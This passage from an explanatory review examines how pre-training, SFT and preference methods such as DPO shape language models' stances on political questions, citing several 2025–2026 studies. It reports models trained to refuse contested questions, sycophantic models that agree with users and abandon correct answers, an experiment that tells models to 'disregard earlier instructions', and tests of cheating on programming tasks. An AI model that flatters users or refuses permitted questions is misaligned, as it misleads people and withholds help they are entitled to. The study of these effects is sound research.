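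Developers can remove some conflicts by adding better responses to the data. Tsoi and Dönmez cite 2025 work by Moxin Li and colleagues, who reduced conflicts by rewriting responses. For the trade-offs that remain, someone has to choose how much weight to give each objective. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF at several weights, and helpfulness rose while harmlessness fell as the weight shifted. For users who want a balance in between, they averaged the parameters of the two nearest models. Overall, the averaged model came closer than the nearest existing model to one trained for that balance, but neither matched it reliably.

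## Which training stage sets the model's stance on contested questions

Most of the DPO runs described so far started from a model that had already gone through SFT, and that model may have leaned one way on immigration or abortion before DPO began. Testing only the finished model can't show whether the lean came from the pretraining text, the SFT examples or the annotators' votes, so researchers have to test the model at several points during training.

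### Stances after SFT

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of three to eight billion parameters. They took 550 questions from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these judgements by topic. The results show which way a model leans, but not whether its answers match the split of opinion in any population.

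The researchers compared two SFT datasets, both meant to teach a model to follow instructions rather than hold opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 human-written examples.

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Checkpoints were saved every 500 updates out of about 6,000, so that measurement probably comes from the first checkpoint, and the change may have happened even sooner. SFT on Alpaca, starting from the same base model, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by only 0.01.

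These shifts match the stances in the training data. Of the training examples most similar to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

"Neutral" can mean a balanced answer or no answer. Bhatia and colleagues checked 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals. SFT on WildChat therefore largely trained models to refuse such questions, as GPT-3.5 did.

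### Preference pairs with little difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on UltraFeedback and Anthropic's preference data. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β / length of y⁺) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / length of y⁻) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, and γ is the margin by which the chosen one should win.

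On UltraFeedback, DPO shifted the model's stances on abortion, immigration and climate action by at most 0.13. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, and SimPO raised it by 0.27. The researchers call all these shifts minimal. That is fair for DPO, but SimPO's largest shift is about 70% as large as the 0.38 shift from SFT.

The researchers attribute the small changes to a low value gap, meaning that in most pairs from both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or wording. If both responses give equally neutral accounts of abortion law and the chosen one is better organised, the model learns to organise its answers better. This fits the earlier evidence that annotators disagree mostly about style, and that different models seldom express different values when answering the same prompt.

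### Pairs with opposite stances

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with a large value gap. For 9,453 prompts, they had a larger Qwen model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models with the supporting response always chosen and another with the opposing one always chosen. The table shows the changes they report, averaged over the 11 topics, for models already trained with SFT on WildChat.

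| Average change in the probability of the chosen stance | Trained to support | Trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama 3 3B | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| DPO, Qwen 3 4B | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO, Llama 3 3B | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| SimPO, Qwen 3 4B | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| PPO, Llama 3 3B | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| PPO, Qwen 3 4B | −0.02 | +0.01 |

DPO can therefore shift a model's stance substantially when the two responses in each pair take different stances, so the small shifts on UltraFeedback were not due to a general limitation of DPO.

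Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but only partly installs the opposite one. Their example is Llama on immigration, where support rose by 0.53 in one run and opposition by 0.46 in the other. The paper's text gives the second figure as a change in support, but this appears to be a mistake, because in the full results it is the rise in opposition, and support fell by 0.06.

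The Qwen results fit the conclusion better. On immigration, support rose by 0.56 in one run, while opposition rose by only 0.16 in the other. When the researchers trained Qwen to oppose climate action, support fell by 0.37 but opposition rose by 0.08, because most of the lost probability went to neutral answers. The pattern is much less clear for Llama. Training it to oppose a position moved it slightly further on average than training it to support one, and opposition to abortion rose by 0.90. However, Llama had been almost entirely neutral on abortion, so DPO was replacing neutral answers there rather than support.

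A low starting point explains some of the difference. If training raises the log-odds of a stance by 2, a stance the model expressed 50% of the time rises to 88%, while one it expressed 10% of the time rises to only 45%. DPO measures change from its reference model, so a stance that is rare after SFT needs a larger change to become dominant. Since every label here favours the same side, longer training should still move the model further towards that side.

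The paper also reverses the effect of β. It says that smaller values keep a DPO model closer to the reference model, that larger values allow bigger changes, and that runs at several values confirm this. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the opposite is true for contradictory labels, and the paper itself describes the PPO penalty in the usual way. In a short run, a larger β might produce larger early updates because it multiplies the gradient, but common optimisers largely cancel that effect. The passage is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing β.

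#### PPO and SimPO

PPO hardly moved the WildChat models. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and they found larger shifts when they reduced it. But they also report that PPO raised opposition in the models trained on Alpaca by an average of 0.36, more than DPO's 0.27. The paper gives identical stance changes for Llama and Qwen in this experiment, so at least one set must be an error. If the figures are right for either model, PPO does not always preserve the stance from SFT. One possible reason for the difference between the WildChat and Alpaca results is that PPO learns from answers the model writes itself, and a model that nearly always stays neutral writes few opinionated answers for the reward to reinforce.

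The researchers suggest that SimPO training has less effect once the chosen response leads by the required margin, γ. If that were the main reason, a larger γ should have moved the models further, but changing it made little difference. The learning rate could also be responsible, since it was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The rates aren't directly comparable because the three losses produce gradients of different sizes, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of its settings.

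### Balanced votes after one-sided SFT

In these pairs, every label favoured the same side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead varied the mix of opinions in the training data. They used American survey questions whose most common answer differs between two groups, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They reworded each training question 25 times and built datasets in which one group's answer made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

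On questions the training data covered, models trained with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO both leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full distribution of answers instead of counting only the most probable one, which would exaggerate any lean. A model that fully minimised the SFT loss would reproduce the split in its training data, so SFT may preserve a split less faithfully in practice than in theory.

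The most informative test started with 11 Llama models that, after SFT, ranged from almost always giving the Republican answer to almost always giving the Democratic one. The researchers then trained each model again on every mixture of the two groups' data. A second round of SFT overwrote the first. Whatever its original leaning, a model gave the two groups' answers equally often when its new data were roughly balanced.

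DPO on balanced data left each model close to where it started, as the formula for an even vote predicts. Moving a strongly partisan model back to the middle required a clear majority of labels for the other side. So if SFT makes a model partisan, it can stay partisan even when developers collect perfectly balanced votes for DPO.

The first round of SFT also affected how firmly a model kept its later stance. Liu and colleagues told Democratic-leaning models to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 14% for those that already leaned Democratic after the first stage.

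### Before SFT

Some of a model's stance comes from pre-training, which *Value Drifts* leaves aside. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from the training data of Olmo 3 and two older models. In Olmo 3's main pre-training text, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data, although fewer than 3% of the documents in either dataset had any political leaning.

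Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (0.88), and most base models already showed this correlation. Eight issues are too few to establish which dataset caused a stance, and the counts don't compare chosen with rejected responses. Still, SFT may often strengthen a lean the base model already has.

Comparing checkpoints with public opinion gives less consistent results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tests the four published stages of Olmo 2 7B against three surveys. Researchers asked the model either to state the percentage of people who would choose each answer or to give its own answer five times. A score of 100 means the model's distribution is identical to the survey's.

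| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion, stated percentages | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| US opinion, repeated answers | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 72.3 |
| Science and health worldwide, stated percentages | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Science and health worldwide, repeated answers | 79.2 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| World Values Survey, stated percentages | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
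| World Values Survey, repeated answers | 70.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 |

When models stated percentages, the largest changes on the first two surveys came with SFT, and both worsened the match with people's responses. On the World Values Survey, SFT and DPO each improved the match. When models answered repeatedly instead, the largest drop in the match with US opinion came in the last stage. Kambhatla and colleagues had only four to six test questions for each demographic group, so small differences mean little. A model can also get worse at writing out percentages without changing its opinions. These results therefore don't support a general claim that SFT or DPO moves models away from public opinion.

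### When DPO changes more than the pairs suggest

The value gap may also miss some of what DPO teaches. Sycophancy is relevant because a sycophantic model's stance depends on who is asking. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families at every training stage. In one test, users described their beliefs and asked which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology the model supported. Agreeing with the user half the time would count as neutral.

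| Share of answers that agree with the user | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because the SFT models' sycophancy scores on their three benchmarks were already at least 92% of those measured after preference training. That percentage somewhat understates how much preference training adds, because it includes the score the base model already had. For Tülu 3, DPO accounts for 7 of the 20 points gained between the base model and the DPO model. For Olmo 3, the largest rise came in the final reinforcement learning, after DPO.

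The earlier finding that Olmo 3 gave up correct answers more often after its DPO stage suggests the opposite. Hardly any of the training pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more DPO models, varying which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The trained model became more sycophantic when the model that wrote the chosen responses was much more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected responses. It gave in 35% of the time with the original pair of models, and 0.6% of the time when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

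So preference pairs that each look neutral can still shift a model's behaviour when combined. A classifier that compares stances pair by pair, as in *Value Drifts*, could miss this effect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also found a large DPO effect in Olmo 3.1 32B, where the influence of a user's stated stance on the model's agreement rose from +19 to +42. Neither study shows that DPO moves a model towards one side of a political question in this way, but a low value gap doesn't rule it out.

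### Who settles the question

Suppose the SFT examples about abortion are all refusals to discuss it. The developers then sample two responses to a question about abortion, and both are refusals. Annotators who disagree deeply about abortion can only pick the more polite one. DPO on their choices makes the model more polite, but it still refuses. The refusal comes from the choices of whoever wrote the SFT data rather than from DPO ignoring one side.

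In other cases, DPO is responsible. In the experiment with survey opinions from three countries, the model had partly learned each country's split during SFT, and DPO then moved it away from that split. Testing the model just before and just after DPO can separate these two cases, which testing only the finished model cannot do.

Another model often writes the SFT data, and its influence can be hard to see. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on answers that politically slanted or otherwise one-sided models had given to school maths problems and other ordinary tasks. The small models picked up some of those models' leanings, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Deleting examples with unwanted opinions may therefore not be enough. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports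 that filtering undesirable behaviour out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026), by the same team, provides some evidence from inside a closed developer. Josh Engels and colleagues applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models. The SFT-only and production models behaved similarly in tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers attribute this behaviour to pre-training and SFT together, but they did not report results for the pre-trained models alone, so the comparison can't show how much SFT contributed. They caution against extending the finding to other model families or future Gemini models.

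None of those tests measured stances on contested questions, and safe behaviour could stay stable in later training while political opinions shift. Outside researchers can't test this, because closed developers rarely release their intermediate checkpoints or SFT data. Most of the open models in these studies have three to eight billion parameters, and their training may differ greatly from that of a much larger commercial model, particularly in how much reinforcement learning follows SFT. Google DeepMind has both versions of its two Gemini models, so it could ask each version the 550 questions from *Value Drifts*.
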